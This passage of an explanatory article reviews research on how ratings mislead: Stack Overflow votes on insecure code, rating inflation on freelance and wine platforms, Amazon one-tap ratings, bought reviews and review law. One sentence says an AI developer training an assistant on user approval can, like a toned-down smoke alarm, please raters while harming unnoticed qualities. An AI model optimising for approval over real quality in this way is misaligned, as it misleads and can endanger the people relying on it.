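The two teams' estimates of the tool's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, differ so widely that neither the trend nor the gap between accepted and other answers is reliable. In the raw results, insecure answers became about four times as common among accepted answers, and accepted answers went from slightly safer than the others to slightly less safe. But Jallow and Bugiel measured the tool's precision at 11%. If that figure applied to both kinds of answer, the tool would have correctly found a flaw in only about 0.85% of accepted answers and 0.73% of the others. Correcting the original figures with the original precision gives 1.5% and 1.8%, so the share for accepted answers would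 have fallen by about half instead of rising fourfold.

The gap could also come from how the tool works. DICOS can only flag an answer that somebody has edited, and Zhang and colleagues found that accepted answers were more likely than others to be edited after a warning. Accepted answers may therefore have more changes that look like repairs, even if they are just as safe. The tool also misses flaws in code that nobody has edited, and these may be the majority. In another of the six studies, which covered C and C++, Jallow and Bugiel found that 80.6% of the snippets with weaknesses had never been revised.

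In that C and C++ study, the number of flawed snippets rose from 11,748 to 30,254 while the number of snippets examined grew by about 30%, which appeared to show quality getting worse. However, the replication used a newer version of the flaw-detection program and skipped a step that had removed code in other languages, so an unknown part of the rise may come from these changes.

### What votes reflect

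In the two largest groups of copied code in the 2019 audit, askers accepted insecure answers more often than secure ones. The largest secure group consisted of 65 near-identical snippets for letting an Android app log in through Facebook. Askers accepted only 18 of them (28%), because most of the others were relevant but didn't solve the problem. The largest insecure group consisted of 32 snippets that disabled certificate checks, and askers accepted 13 (41%). Only one of the 32 answers warned against using the code in a finished product, and another six had a comment about the danger. Two groups are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with askers accepting answers that make the error go away.

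A vote therefore means that somebody with a similar problem, using the software of that time, probably found the answer helpful. No audit described here tested whether highly voted answers solve the stated problem more often than others, and votes might well track that better than they track security. Programmers usually learn within minutes whether code runs, but security flaws, like safety flaws in car seats, stay hidden. The distinction also matters outside Stack Overflow, because researchers have judged ChatGPT's answers against the site's and developers have used forum votes to train AI models.

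A faulty answer can still be good in other respects. It may explain a concept clearly, or include a dead link beside correct code. Liu and colleagues found broken links on answers with every kind of score. The links usually worked when people voted, so the votes couldn't reflect the later breakage. An audit that counts only links, or only encryption settings, will therefore find that votes are a poor guide to that measure. Such a result shows that votes miss faults that voters couldn't check or had no reason to check, not that votes are worthless overall.

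### Changing the order of answers

Zhang and his co-authors sent their findings to Stack Overflow's staff, who agreed that "obsolete info is an ongoing issue on the site" and were interested in labels showing which version of a language or tool an answer applied to. Such labels would help readers using old software as well as new, because nobody would have to decide which answer is best.

For years Stack Overflow placed the accepted answer at the top of the page, whatever its score. It stopped doing so in 2021 and later added a sorting option called Trending, which gives recent votes more weight than old ones. The default order is still by total score.

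An invented example shows how much recency can matter. Suppose an outdated answer has 200 votes and still gains 10 a year from readers who don't know better. A new, correct answer starts at zero and gains 30 a year. Under the total score, the new answer catches up after ten years. Now suppose that each vote loses half its weight every year, and that all 200 old votes have full weight on the day the new answer appears. After t years the two scores are

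old answer: 200 × 2^(−t) + 10 × (1 − 2^(−t)) / ln 2

new answer: 30 × (1 − 2^(−t)) / ln 2

These are equal when t is about 3, so the correct answer reaches the top seven years sooner. Stack Overflow's formula may weight votes differently. The example also assumes that the new answer gets more votes than the old one while it is still lower on the page, where fewer people see it. If that position cut the new answer's votes to 10 a year, it would never pass the old one under either system.

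Giving old votes less weight leaves fewer votes to average out chance. An answer about a rarely used feature may receive two votes a year, and with most of its history discounted, one careless vote could move it up or down the page. Old votes are also still accurate for things that don't change, such as how to reverse a list or how a sorting method works. A fast decay suits Android much better than it suits mathematics, because Android was changing by about 115 updates a month in one study that Zhang cites.

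Unpinning the accepted answer from the top helps most when the asker has left and later voters have found a better answer. Neither this change nor giving recent votes more weight does much about security. Code that fails to check a certificate is no easier for voters to spot now than it was in 2010, so an insecure answer's recent score is no better a guide to its safety than its older score.

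## Rising star ratings in online marketplaces

Star ratings can become misleading when raters change their standards, just as old Stack Overflow votes become misleading when software changes. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers hire remote workers for jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. Workers' average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts that earned five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Nearly half of the rise in the average happened in 2007.

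Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable asset, and a service marketplace. The service marketplace assigns each customer a nearby provider, so the rise there can't be due to customers getting better at choosing.

Such a rise could mean that employers became more satisfied because workers improved, prices fell or the site matched people better. It could also mean that employers lowered their standards and gave higher scores for the same work, and only this is rating inflation.

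Filippas and his co-authors first checked whether a changing mix of users or jobs explained the rise in scores. Scores rose similarly for first-time and experienced employers, for new and experienced workers, for first and repeat contracts between the same two people, for jobs under $100 and over $1,000, and within the two most common types of task. A changing mix can't explain the trend, but all kinds of work might have improved.

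### Private scores on the same contracts

No laboratory tests freelancers' work, so the researchers looked for a second measure of each employer's satisfaction that was less likely to inflate. If star ratings rise faster than this measure, the difference is an estimate of inflation.

Besides collecting public ratings, the labour market's owners privately asked employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers.

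| Would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Of these, share whose public score was above 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 96% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 16% |

About 15% of employers privately said they probably or definitely wouldn't rehire the worker, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave the worker at least four stars. Almost no employers praised a worker privately after giving a bad public rating.

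Some of these employers may have been fair rather than generous, because skills and quality of work count for only 40% of the public score, which is a weighted average of six marks. The other four marks cover availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation. But a worker with one star for skills and quality and five for everything else would score 3.4, so an employer who gave four stars must have rated the work fairly generously too.

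The researchers tracked public and private scores for the same contracts from June 2014 to February 2015, because a gap at one moment doesn't show that standards were falling. The private question asked employers how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Private scores fell while public scores rose slightly, which greater satisfaction can't explain. However, the comparison covers only nine months, and most of the rise in public scores had already happened by then.

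### Review text and repeated phrases

Written reviews cover the whole period. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of their data to predict a review's star rating from its text, then applied it to every later review. The predictions estimate the stars employers would have given under their original standards.

Actual scores rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, while predicted scores rose only to 4.25. The remaining 0.61 stars, about 68% of the increase, were unexplained. With a second model, trained on 10,555 reviews from a later period, the unexplained share was 56.6%.

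The researchers regard these estimates as lower bounds because written praise can inflate too, with "great" replacing "good". The language of reviews became more positive while private scores were falling, which is some evidence for this.

However, an imperfect model could also make the estimate of inflation too high. If a short review gives few clues about the employer's satisfaction, the model's best prediction stays close to the average score in its training data. The predictions then reflect only part of any real improvement. If they reflected half, the real improvement would have been 0.58 stars instead of 0.29, and inflation would account for only about 36% of the increase.

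The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an early version, attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards. The abstract of the journal version (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes only "much of" the increase to them. Inflation was substantial in all three versions, but its exact share of the increase depends on the method.

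The researchers also did a simpler check, without a model, by comparing the stars given with identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Scores also rose for "unresponsive", "would not hire again" and "good job". This could partly reflect a change in language, if people in 2015 called milder failures terrible, but that is less likely to explain the rise for plain statements such as "would not hire again".

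### Why low scores become harder to give

Employers and workers in this market rate each other, but neither sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed. An employer can therefore give a bad rating without fear of getting one in revenge. The worker can still complain, criticise the employer elsewhere or refuse further work, and many employers may not want to damage someone's livelihood. Filippas and his co-authors call these deterrents "reflected costs", because part of the harm to the worker comes back to the rater.

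A constant reflected cost would explain why scores are high, but not why they keep rising. The researchers argue that the reflected cost of a particular score grows as the average rises. A four-star rating helps a worker when the average is 3.74, but makes them look worse than nearly everyone else when it is 4.85. An employer who doesn't want to harm the worker then has to give five stars, which raises the average further and makes four stars look even worse.

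Their formal model is simpler, with only good and bad ratings. Some workers are more likely than others to do a job well, and future employers pay workers according to what their latest rating suggests. An employer who receives bad work can report it, which brings a small benefit from being honest, or hide it behind a good rating. Employer i hides it if

b ≤ c_i × Δw

where b is the benefit of honesty, Δw is the pay the worker would lose, and c_i is the fraction of that loss the employer feels.

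Suppose half the workers succeed at 80% of their jobs and the other half at 20%. If everyone rates honestly, a worker has a 68% chance of succeeding next time after a good rating and a 32% chance after a bad one. If a successful job is worth $100, a bad rating lowers the worker's pay by $36. Now suppose every employer values honesty at $10 but also feels some share of the worker's loss, and that share is spread evenly across employers from 0% to 100%. With a $36 loss, employers who feel more than 28% of it will give bad work a good rating. As more employers do this, good ratings become less informative and the pay gap shrinks. The market settles when 43% of employers would report bad work and the gap is $23. At that point, 78% of jobs get good ratings, although only 50% succeed.

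This model explains why ratings end up too high and why the rise slows down, as it did in the data. But the researchers argue verbally that a bad rating becomes more costly as inflation spreads, while in the model's example the cost falls from $36 to $23. It falls because a bad rating in the model always means bad work, so its meaning can't get worse over time. The verbal argument requires middling scores, such as four stars, to shift from praise to criticism. The argument is plausible, but the model doesn't prove it.

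Under both versions of the argument, ratings should inflate less where a low score doesn't hurt a particular person, as when a buyer rates a kettle. The researchers note that product and film ratings tend to be more spread out and sometimes fall over time.

### What happened when private scores became public

In March 2015 the labour market's owners began to show each worker's average private score on the worker's profile. They updated the average only after five new scores had come in, to make it hard for workers to tell who had given which. A low private score now harmed the worker.

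Private scores began to rise after the change, which suggests that fear of angry workers wasn't the only reason employers had been generous in public. Written reviews became only slightly more positive, so better work can't explain most of the increase. After the change, private scores were on average 0.13 points higher than the text of the reviews predicted. In the researchers' preferred estimate, which allows for a trend, this gap widened by 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.01 points each month.

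These effects are small on a scale where the average was above 9. They equal about 8% of the typical variation in the gap between private scores and predictions. The change also applied to everyone at the same time, so the researchers had no group of employers whose scores stayed private and used the written reviews as a substitute comparison. Within these limits, the timing supports the view that people rate more kindly when they know the rating matters to someone.

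The researchers see the result mainly as evidence of employers' concern for the worker, but they mention other possible explanations. Workers may have told employers that private scores now mattered, or offered to fix a bad job in return for a better score. Anonymity wouldn't prevent either. In a survey of the site's employers reported by Filippas and colleagues, 20% had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Employers who were privately unhappy were also much more likely to leave no public rating, which is why some scoring methods count missing feedback as a signal.

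Evidence from Airbnb also suggests that fear of retaliation is not the main reason ratings are so high. When the company started revealing hosts' and guests' reviews at the same time, so that neither could retaliate in their own review, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite.

### How much information the stars lose

Star ratings stop at five, so as more workers reach the top, future employers can no longer distinguish excellent workers from merely adequate ones. Prices have no upper limit, so even after decades of increases, buyers can still tell which of two sandwiches costs more.

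Information theory gives a rough measure of how much information ratings lose as five stars become more common. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. Knowing whether a contract earned five stars gave about 0.91 bits when 33% of contracts did, and about 0.61 bits when 85% did. These figures are upper limits on what the rating could reveal about a worker. The real amount is smaller because employers also differ in how they rate.

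Filippas and his co-authors therefore split the variation in each quarter's scores into differences between workers' averages and differences between scores for the same worker's jobs. The share that came from differences within the same worker's scores rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016, so a worker's score on one job became much less useful for predicting their score on the next.

This interpretation assumes that workers' abilities stayed equally spread out. If the worst workers had left the site, scores would differ less between workers because the workers themselves differed less. The method also fits a separate average to each worker. If everyone had only two jobs in a quarter, it would attribute about half of purely random variation to differences between workers, and that share would shrink as they did more jobs. Some of the apparent loss could therefore come from workers doing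 more jobs per quarter in later years, though the researchers found similar results when they changed the minimum number of jobs.

### Wine ratings and review text

Ratings of products can inflate too. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) analysed 5.45 million English-language reviews on the wine app Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020. When they predicted each rating from the text of its review, the average prediction stayed at about 3.76 throughout. A separate measure of how positive the wording was showed no upward trend either.

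Unlike the labour market model, they trained this one on reviews from every year, so its predictions reflect the average standard of the whole period, not the standard of 2014. Actual ratings were below the predictions in 2014 and had reached or passed them by 2020, which is consistent with people gradually giving more stars for similar descriptions.

The sample may exaggerate the rise. Janssen and Ribar collected up to 100 of the most recent reviews of each wine, so a popular wine's older reviews are missing. Reviews from 2014 must come mostly from wines that few people have reviewed since. Popular wines tend to score higher on Vivino, so part of the increase could come from popular wines making up more of the later reviews.

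The researchers expected reviewers with many followers to keep their standards steady, since followers might notice a change. They counted the roughly 18% of reviewers with the most followers as experts. Experts' ratings also rose, but the paper's figures conflict on whether they rose more or less than other reviewers' ratings.

Ratings also rose on Vivino, which suggests that concern for the person being rated is not the only cause of inflation, since a three-star review of a large producer's Bordeaux harms nobody the reviewer knows. The rise was much smaller than in the labour market, 0.19 stars compared with 1.11, so such concern may still explain much of the difference. Janssen and Ribar mention other possible causes, including changes in who leaves reviews, social pressure and manipulated ratings.

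Both studies suggest that review text keeps some information that stars lose. An employer who sees 2.4 stars and the word "terrible" learns more than one who sees only the stars. Janssen and Ribar also cite earlier studies in which text was a better guide to product quality than numbers alone. ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* includes their advice to read reviews as well as look at the stars.

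The model predicted stars more accurately from experts' reviews, with a typical error of 0.50 stars, than from other people's, with a typical error of 0.60. Experts more often wrote about acidity and tannin, whereas "smooth", which can mean several things, was the eighth most common word in the other reviews. Predictions from longer reviews were no more accurate. A lower error shows only that the words match the reviewer's own stars more closely. Testing whether they match the wine's quality would need an independent measure, such as a blind tasting.

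### One-tap ratings on Amazon

Until 2019, Amazon customers had to write a review to rate a product. That September, Amazon began testing a button that let them leave only a star rating, as Klie (2019) reported in *Amazon Testing One-Tap Ratings for Customer Feedback*. By 2020, only 21,467 of the 195,483 ratings for Apple's AirPods came with text, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Products on Amazon Have a Lot More Reviews*.

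After Amazon introduced the button, the average book's rating rose from 4.37 to 4.46 and ratings became more alike, according to Frankfurt School of Finance and Management. Matthias Mahlendorf and Oliver Hegers studied weekly ratings of about 400,000 books on Amazon, using about 31,000 books on the readers' site LibraryThing as a control group. They concluded that easier rating had made ratings less informative. Some observers had expected the button to make averages more accurate, because more ratings from genuine customers would dilute the five-star reviews that some sellers pay for. Averages would then fall and differ more between products.

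The higher average need not be inflation in the sense used here, because it could have risen without anyone lowering their standards. Marketplace Pulse's *More Reviews on Amazon as a Result of the New “Ratings” System* reports that AirPods continued to receive about 20 written reviews a day after Amazon introduced one-tap ratings, which added another 30 a day and later 40. This suggests that most one-tap ratings came from people who would not have written a review. If people with complaints had been more willing to write, the old average was too low, and adding ratings from satisfied buyers corrected it.

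A smaller spread between products' average ratings also doesn't prove that information was lost, because part of the spread was always chance. If books' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, and individual ratings vary around them with a standard deviation of 1.0, the displayed averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.28 with 25 ratings per book. With 100 ratings it falls to 0.22, even though each average is more accurate. A better test would compare ratings with an independent measure, such as the Consumer Reports scores de Langhe's team used, and check whether they agreed more or less closely after the change.

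*Harvesting Ratings*, the economic model of how sellers use prices to earn good ratings, gives a theoretical reason to expect harm from making ratings easier to leave. In the model, leaving a rating takes effort, so buyers do it only when a purchase was worth much more or much less to them than the price they paid. Reducing that effort brings in buyers whose experience was only mildly good. A new seller of a poor lamp can then collect more praise by starting with a low price, and later buyers can't tell whether the praise was for the lamp or the price. Ratings become more numerous but less informative, and sellers of good lamps have more difficulty establishing themselves. The model assumes that buyers see past ratings but not the prices behind them, and *Harvesting Ratings* suggests including the price paid in the rating display.

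### How inflated ratings change what people buy

Aziz, Li and Telang, in *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, tested how rating inflation affects buyers with a food-delivery company in a large Asian city. About 14 months before the study, the company had lowered its ratings and spread them out because it found them too similar to be useful. In one neighbourhood, 35 of the 48 restaurants had been rated 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3. In April 2017 the researchers restored the old, higher ratings in that neighbourhood for four weeks and left the rest of the city unchanged. The food was the same, so changes in orders relative to other neighbourhoods probably came from the displayed ratings.

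People in the neighbourhood ordered more often but tried fewer restaurants that were new to them, and sales became more concentrated among the popular ones. Aziz and his co-authors reason that when ratings hardly differ, people rely on what they already know. The experiment covered one neighbourhood, which the researchers did not pick at random, and its four weeks were too short to show whether the extra orders would last.

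The result suggests that a company might tolerate inflated ratings because they increase orders immediately, while the harm to new restaurants may take longer to appear. A company can also correct inflated ratings, as this one did, but only while the underlying averages still differ. If nearly every customer gives five stars, no recalculation can recover the differences. Limiting the number of top marks would prevent this. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the officers they assess. A similar limit is hard to apply to diners, who rate one meal at a time rather than a group.

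## Sellers who buy or solicit reviews

Sellers also raise their ratings by buying reviews. In 2020, anyone who searched Facebook for "Amazon Review" could find private groups where sellers gave away products in return for five-star reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined these groups and recorded which products sellers were promoting and when. Earlier researchers had inferred fake reviews from suspicious patterns, but this team could watch sellers recruit reviewers. On a typical day in 2020, they found about 23 groups with roughly 16,000 members each, and sellers posted over 500 requests a day in each group. Many sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups, so these figures overstate the number of people involved.

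A seller would post a photo of, say, a humidifier and ask for reviews. An interested member got search keywords instead of a link, which made the purchase harder for Amazon to detect. She found the humidifier, paid the full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review with photos and a long text. Amazon labelled the review a "verified purchase" because she had bought the humidifier. The seller then refunded her through PayPal. Sellers also paid a commission on about 15% of the products, averaging $6.24.

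Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimate that each fake review costs the seller the product's manufacturing cost plus about 25% of its price, which covers Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. For a humidifier that costs $10 to make and sells for $30, each review would cost about $17.50.

### Ratings and sales during a campaign

"The Market for Fake Reviews" identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020, and tracked their ratings, reviews and sales on Amazon. Few were new or obviously bad. When the recruiting was first observed, they averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than competing products, and only 94 were in their first month. Their sales had typically been falling for several weeks. Almost none came from well-known brands, although brands may buy reviews through more private channels.

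After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the products also moved up in Amazon's search results and kept most of that gain for at least two months after recruiting ended.

Many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so fake reviews may not have caused the whole increase in sales. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which unintentionally created a way to test this. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around then, and those products gained almost no extra reviews. The researchers compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times, after matching the two groups on characteristics such as age and ratings.

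Amazon ranks products by sales, and the bestseller is number 1, so a lower number is better. The rank numbers rose by about 22% for products whose recruiting failed and fell by about 16% for those whose recruiting succeeded. Successful recruiting therefore lowered the number by about 31% compared with failed recruiting. (The paper gives 45.5%, which is how much higher the number was after failed recruiting than after successful recruiting.) The gap disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the deletions had happened four weeks earlier or later.

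The 74 sellers recruited reviewers just as the pandemic reached the United States and shopping habits changed abruptly, which weakens the estimate. The model removes changes that affected all products in a given week, but not changes that affected some products, such as humidifiers, more than others, such as phone cases. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. The abstract of the 2022 journal version, also titled *The Market for Fake Reviews*, still describes the effect on sales as large.

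### Ratings after the buying stopped

Fake reviews could in theory be harmless. A new seller with an excellent lamp and no reviews struggles to attract buyers, and a few bought reviews might solve this "cold-start" problem until genuine praise arrived. Economists disagree about which sellers gain most from fake reviews. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) describes one model in which sellers of good products spend more on manipulation and another in which sellers of bad products do.

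After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell below their level of four weeks before the seller's last Facebook post, and sales fell too. This suggests that good sellers were not the main buyers, since their ratings should have stayed high. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. It rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, which had the strongest justification for buying reviews. Two months after their sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, more than 20% of these newer products' ratings were one-star.

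Part of this rise would happen even if buyers were no unhappier, because fake five-star reviews stop diluting the one-star share. Suppose a product gets ten genuine reviews a week, 15% of them one-star, and its seller adds eight fake five-star reviews. The one-star share falls to about 8%, then returns to 15% when the fakes stop, an 80% increase. The fall in ratings below their level four weeks before the seller's last recruiting post is stronger evidence, because half the campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers hadn't started recruiting by then. Even that level may have included fakes from earlier campaigns that the researchers missed.

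He and colleagues also trained a program to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "broke" and "waste money" marked the later reviews, and the researchers interpret these as complaints about quality from people who felt deceived. But many of the words that marked the earlier reviews were product names, such as "duvet" and "milk frother", so the program may partly have learned which products people were reviewing.

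The study has no independent measure of quality. Its evidence of low quality comes from the ratings of later buyers, who had read inflated reviews and may have rated the products harshly because they expected more or wanted to lower the average. The results show that the products were worse than their ratings suggested, but only laboratory tests could show how they compared with competing products.

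### Which hotels and restaurants cheat

Mayzlin and her co-authors looked for evidence of fake hotel reviews by comparing TripAdvisor with Expedia, without trying to identify individual fakes. At the time, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor. The researchers tested whether the difference between a hotel's reviews on the two sites was larger where someone had more reason to cheat.

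Suppose hotels with a rival next door get 30% bad reviews on TripAdvisor and 25% on Expedia, while isolated hotels get 25% on both. The rivals probably wrote the extra bad reviews on TripAdvisor, because if its users were just harsher, isolated hotels would get more bad reviews there too.

The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews. They also estimated that a hotel next to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 30 reviews with one or two stars. Chains seem to fake reviews less, perhaps because getting caught would risk the reputation of all their hotels.

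These estimates assume that the two sites' users feel the same way about independent hotels. TripAdvisor users could like them more, which would explain the extra praise without any faking. But that preference wouldn't explain why hotels next to independent ones got worse reviews on TripAdvisor.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurants on the review site Yelp, using the reviews that Yelp's filter hid as suspicious as a stand-in for fakes. They report that these reviews were more common for independent restaurants, those with low ratings and those with more close competitors. The method depends on the filter being accurate. Yelp was less likely to filter long reviews, whereas the reviews Amazon deleted were longer on average than those it kept. Either fake reviews differ between the two sites or at least one site uses the wrong criteria to detect them.

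The Amazon data show that a purchase requirement makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't prevent them. Among the manipulated products, 98% of the reviews Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, as did 96% of those it kept. The requirement does more to discourage attacks on competitors. A seller who fakes praise for its own product gets most of the purchase price back as revenue. To fake criticism of a rival, it has to pay that rival the full price, and some of the customers it drives away will buy from other competitors. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that attacking a rival is usually far less profitable than praising one's own product.

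### Gifts, selective requests and changes to the product

Many sellers solicit reviews in milder ways, such as offering a gift or discount for a review of any kind. Researchers call these incentivised reviews, and reviewers normally disclose the incentive. Amazon has run such schemes itself, including one called Vine. People may rate a gift generously, but they have at least used it, whereas many of the paid Facebook reviewers never opened the box.

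Paying for reviews regardless of their stars suits sellers of good products better than sellers of bad ones, who would be paying for criticism. Gandhi and his co-authors report that higher-quality sellers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao tended to join a scheme of this kind, and that it made the market more efficient. Unlike fake reviews, honest ones can also help a seller improve the product.

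A seller can also distort the average using only genuine reviews. Suppose 80 of 100 buyers would give a product five stars and 20 would give it two, for a true average of 4.4. The seller privately asks all of them how satisfied they are, then invites only the happy ones to post a review. If 30% of the happy buyers and 10% of the unhappy ones leave a rating, the displayed average is 4.77. If the seller had invited everyone and 30% of each group had responded, the displayed average would have been 4.4. The seller could still use complaints from the private survey to improve the product.

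Of the ways to raise a rating, changing the product to please raters is the most likely to improve the product. A car-seat maker who reads that the buckle sticks can fix it, which improves both the seat and its rating. This works for qualities that owners notice, but it can harm the ones they don't. A smoke alarm that reacts less readily to burnt toast would annoy fewer owners and might earn more stars, but it could also respond later to a real fire. An AI developer that trains an assistant on its own users' approval can make the same mistake.

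### Losses to shoppers and honest sellers

Gandhi and colleagues built a model of Amazon's market to estimate how much harm fake reviews do. To estimate how many of each product's reviews were fake, they first looked for people who had given five stars to several products that appeared to buy reviews. By this measure, 47% of a manipulated product's reviews were fake on average. The method wrongly counts genuine reviews from people who liked two such products, and it misses people who wrote only one fake review.

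Removing these reviews lowered the manipulated products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars. The researchers then calculated what shoppers would have bought and how sellers would have changed their prices.

| | Without fake reviews | With fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold by sellers who buy reviews | 661,536 | 829,676 |
| Units sold by honest sellers | 4,464,675 | 4,280,030 |
| Profits of sellers who buy reviews | $13.5 million | $17.3 million |
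| Profits of honest sellers | $86.7 million | $82.4 million |
| Shoppers' net benefit | $158.8 million | $157.8 million |

Shoppers' net benefit is the value they get from their purchases minus what they pay. In the model, honest sellers lose about four times as much as shoppers lose in net benefit. Some shoppers would have bought the manipulated product anyway, and others gain because honest sellers cut their prices to compete. The shoppers who lose most are those the fake reviews persuade to switch.

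The draft puts the loss per shopper at 24 cents in its introduction and 15 cents in its results, or at most about 1% of a typical price. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* suggests a larger figure, based on an experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. One product was worse than the others and one was better. Gandhi and his co-authors report that fake reviews made people more likely to choose lower-quality products and cost them about 12 cents for every dollar they spent. The experiment measured direct deception, whereas in the draft's model price cuts offset some of the harm and sellers who buy reviews make only about a sixth of all sales.

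Shoppers may struggle to protect themselves because they seem barely able to recognise products with bought reviews. The researchers showed 401 people Amazon product pages and asked how likely each seller was to have bought reviews. The average answer was 42% for sellers who had and 39% for sellers who hadn't. In a second survey of 100 people who could also read some of the reviews, the averages were 35.2% and 34.8%.

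The size of these answers is hard to interpret because of how the researchers paid for them. A participant who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents if not. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would expect to earn 52 cents by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. The payment therefore rewarded extreme answers over honest ones. But this doesn't explain why people gave nearly the same answers for both kinds of seller.

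Telling shoppers to be suspicious may not help much. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that participants especially distrusted very high ratings, which good products also earn, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is a better clue. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* presents a theoretical model by Knapp in which fake reviews blend in with real ones, and raising awareness has opposite effects on shoppers who already know about fakes and those who don't.

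### What Amazon gains from honest scores

Amazon takes a share of each sale, so it earns more when reviews, honest or not, persuade people to buy. Gandhi and colleagues calculated Amazon's revenue in their sample with and without fake reviews, assuming either that shoppers trusted reviews fully or that they were as suspicious as the people surveyed.

| Amazon's revenue | Shoppers trust reviews | Shoppers are suspicious |
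|---|---|---|
| No fake reviews | $18.77 million | $18.44 million |
| Fake reviews present | $18.90 million | $18.59 million |

The bottom right of the table shows the market as the researchers found it. Amazon would lose about $150,000 if it removed the fake reviews but shoppers stayed suspicious, and gain about $180,000 if shoppers noticed the removal. It would gain even more by leaving the fakes in place and convincing shoppers that reviews were honest, though the researchers doubt that shoppers would stay fooled for long.

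The text of the 2024 draft contradicts this table, claiming that fake reviews slightly raise Amazon's revenue. The table is probably the better guide, because a later version, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), concludes that they ultimately harm the platform. The differences are all 2.5% or less, and the model doesn't include customers who give up on Amazon after several bad purchases. Losing those customers may be Amazon's main reason to act.

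Amazon's record fits these mixed incentives. The company said it spent over $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people in 2019 to fight fraud and abuse of all kinds. Sherry He and colleagues found that Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the manipulated products, compared with 23% on competing ones. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, when most campaigns were already over. The researchers saw little sign that Amazon banned the sellers or moved their products down in search results. They suggest that buying reviews could become unprofitable if Amazon lowered a product's search position when it deleted the product's fake reviews.

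Amazon would also benefit more from visible enforcement than from quiet deletion, because shoppers would have a reason to trust the remaining reviews. In laboratory experiments cited by He et al., labeling fake reviews and leaving them on the page increased people's trust in the site.

### Review law and enforcement

American authorities pursued fake reviews for years under general rules against deception. In 2009 the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims in New York over fake reviews of its business. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that had bought reviews on Amazon.

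In October 2024 the FTC introduced a rule that specifically bans buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to nearly $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The rule also bans incentives that depend on whether a review is positive or negative, so a seller can't offer a gift for a five-star review but may legally be able to offer one for an honest review.

The penalty is far larger than the gain from a single fake review. If a seller expected to make $30 from each one, faking reviews would lose money on average once the chance of paying the full penalty for each exceeded about 1 in 1,700. Whether the rule deters sellers therefore depends mostly on how often the FTC catches them and whether it can collect from those based abroad.

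The United Kingdom has put more of the duty to prevent fake reviews on websites. In 2012 its advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were all honest and came from real travellers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. After an investigation that began in 2020, Google and Amazon gave the authority undertakings in 2025 to do more against fake reviews.

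European Union rules that took effect in 2022 ban businesses from posting or commissioning false reviews. They also require traders who display reviews to explain whether and how they check that reviewers bought or used the product. This explanation would help shoppers tell a site like Expedia from one like TripAdvisor in 2014, though the Facebook groups show that a purchase check alone is weak evidence that a review is genuine.

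### Machine-written reviews

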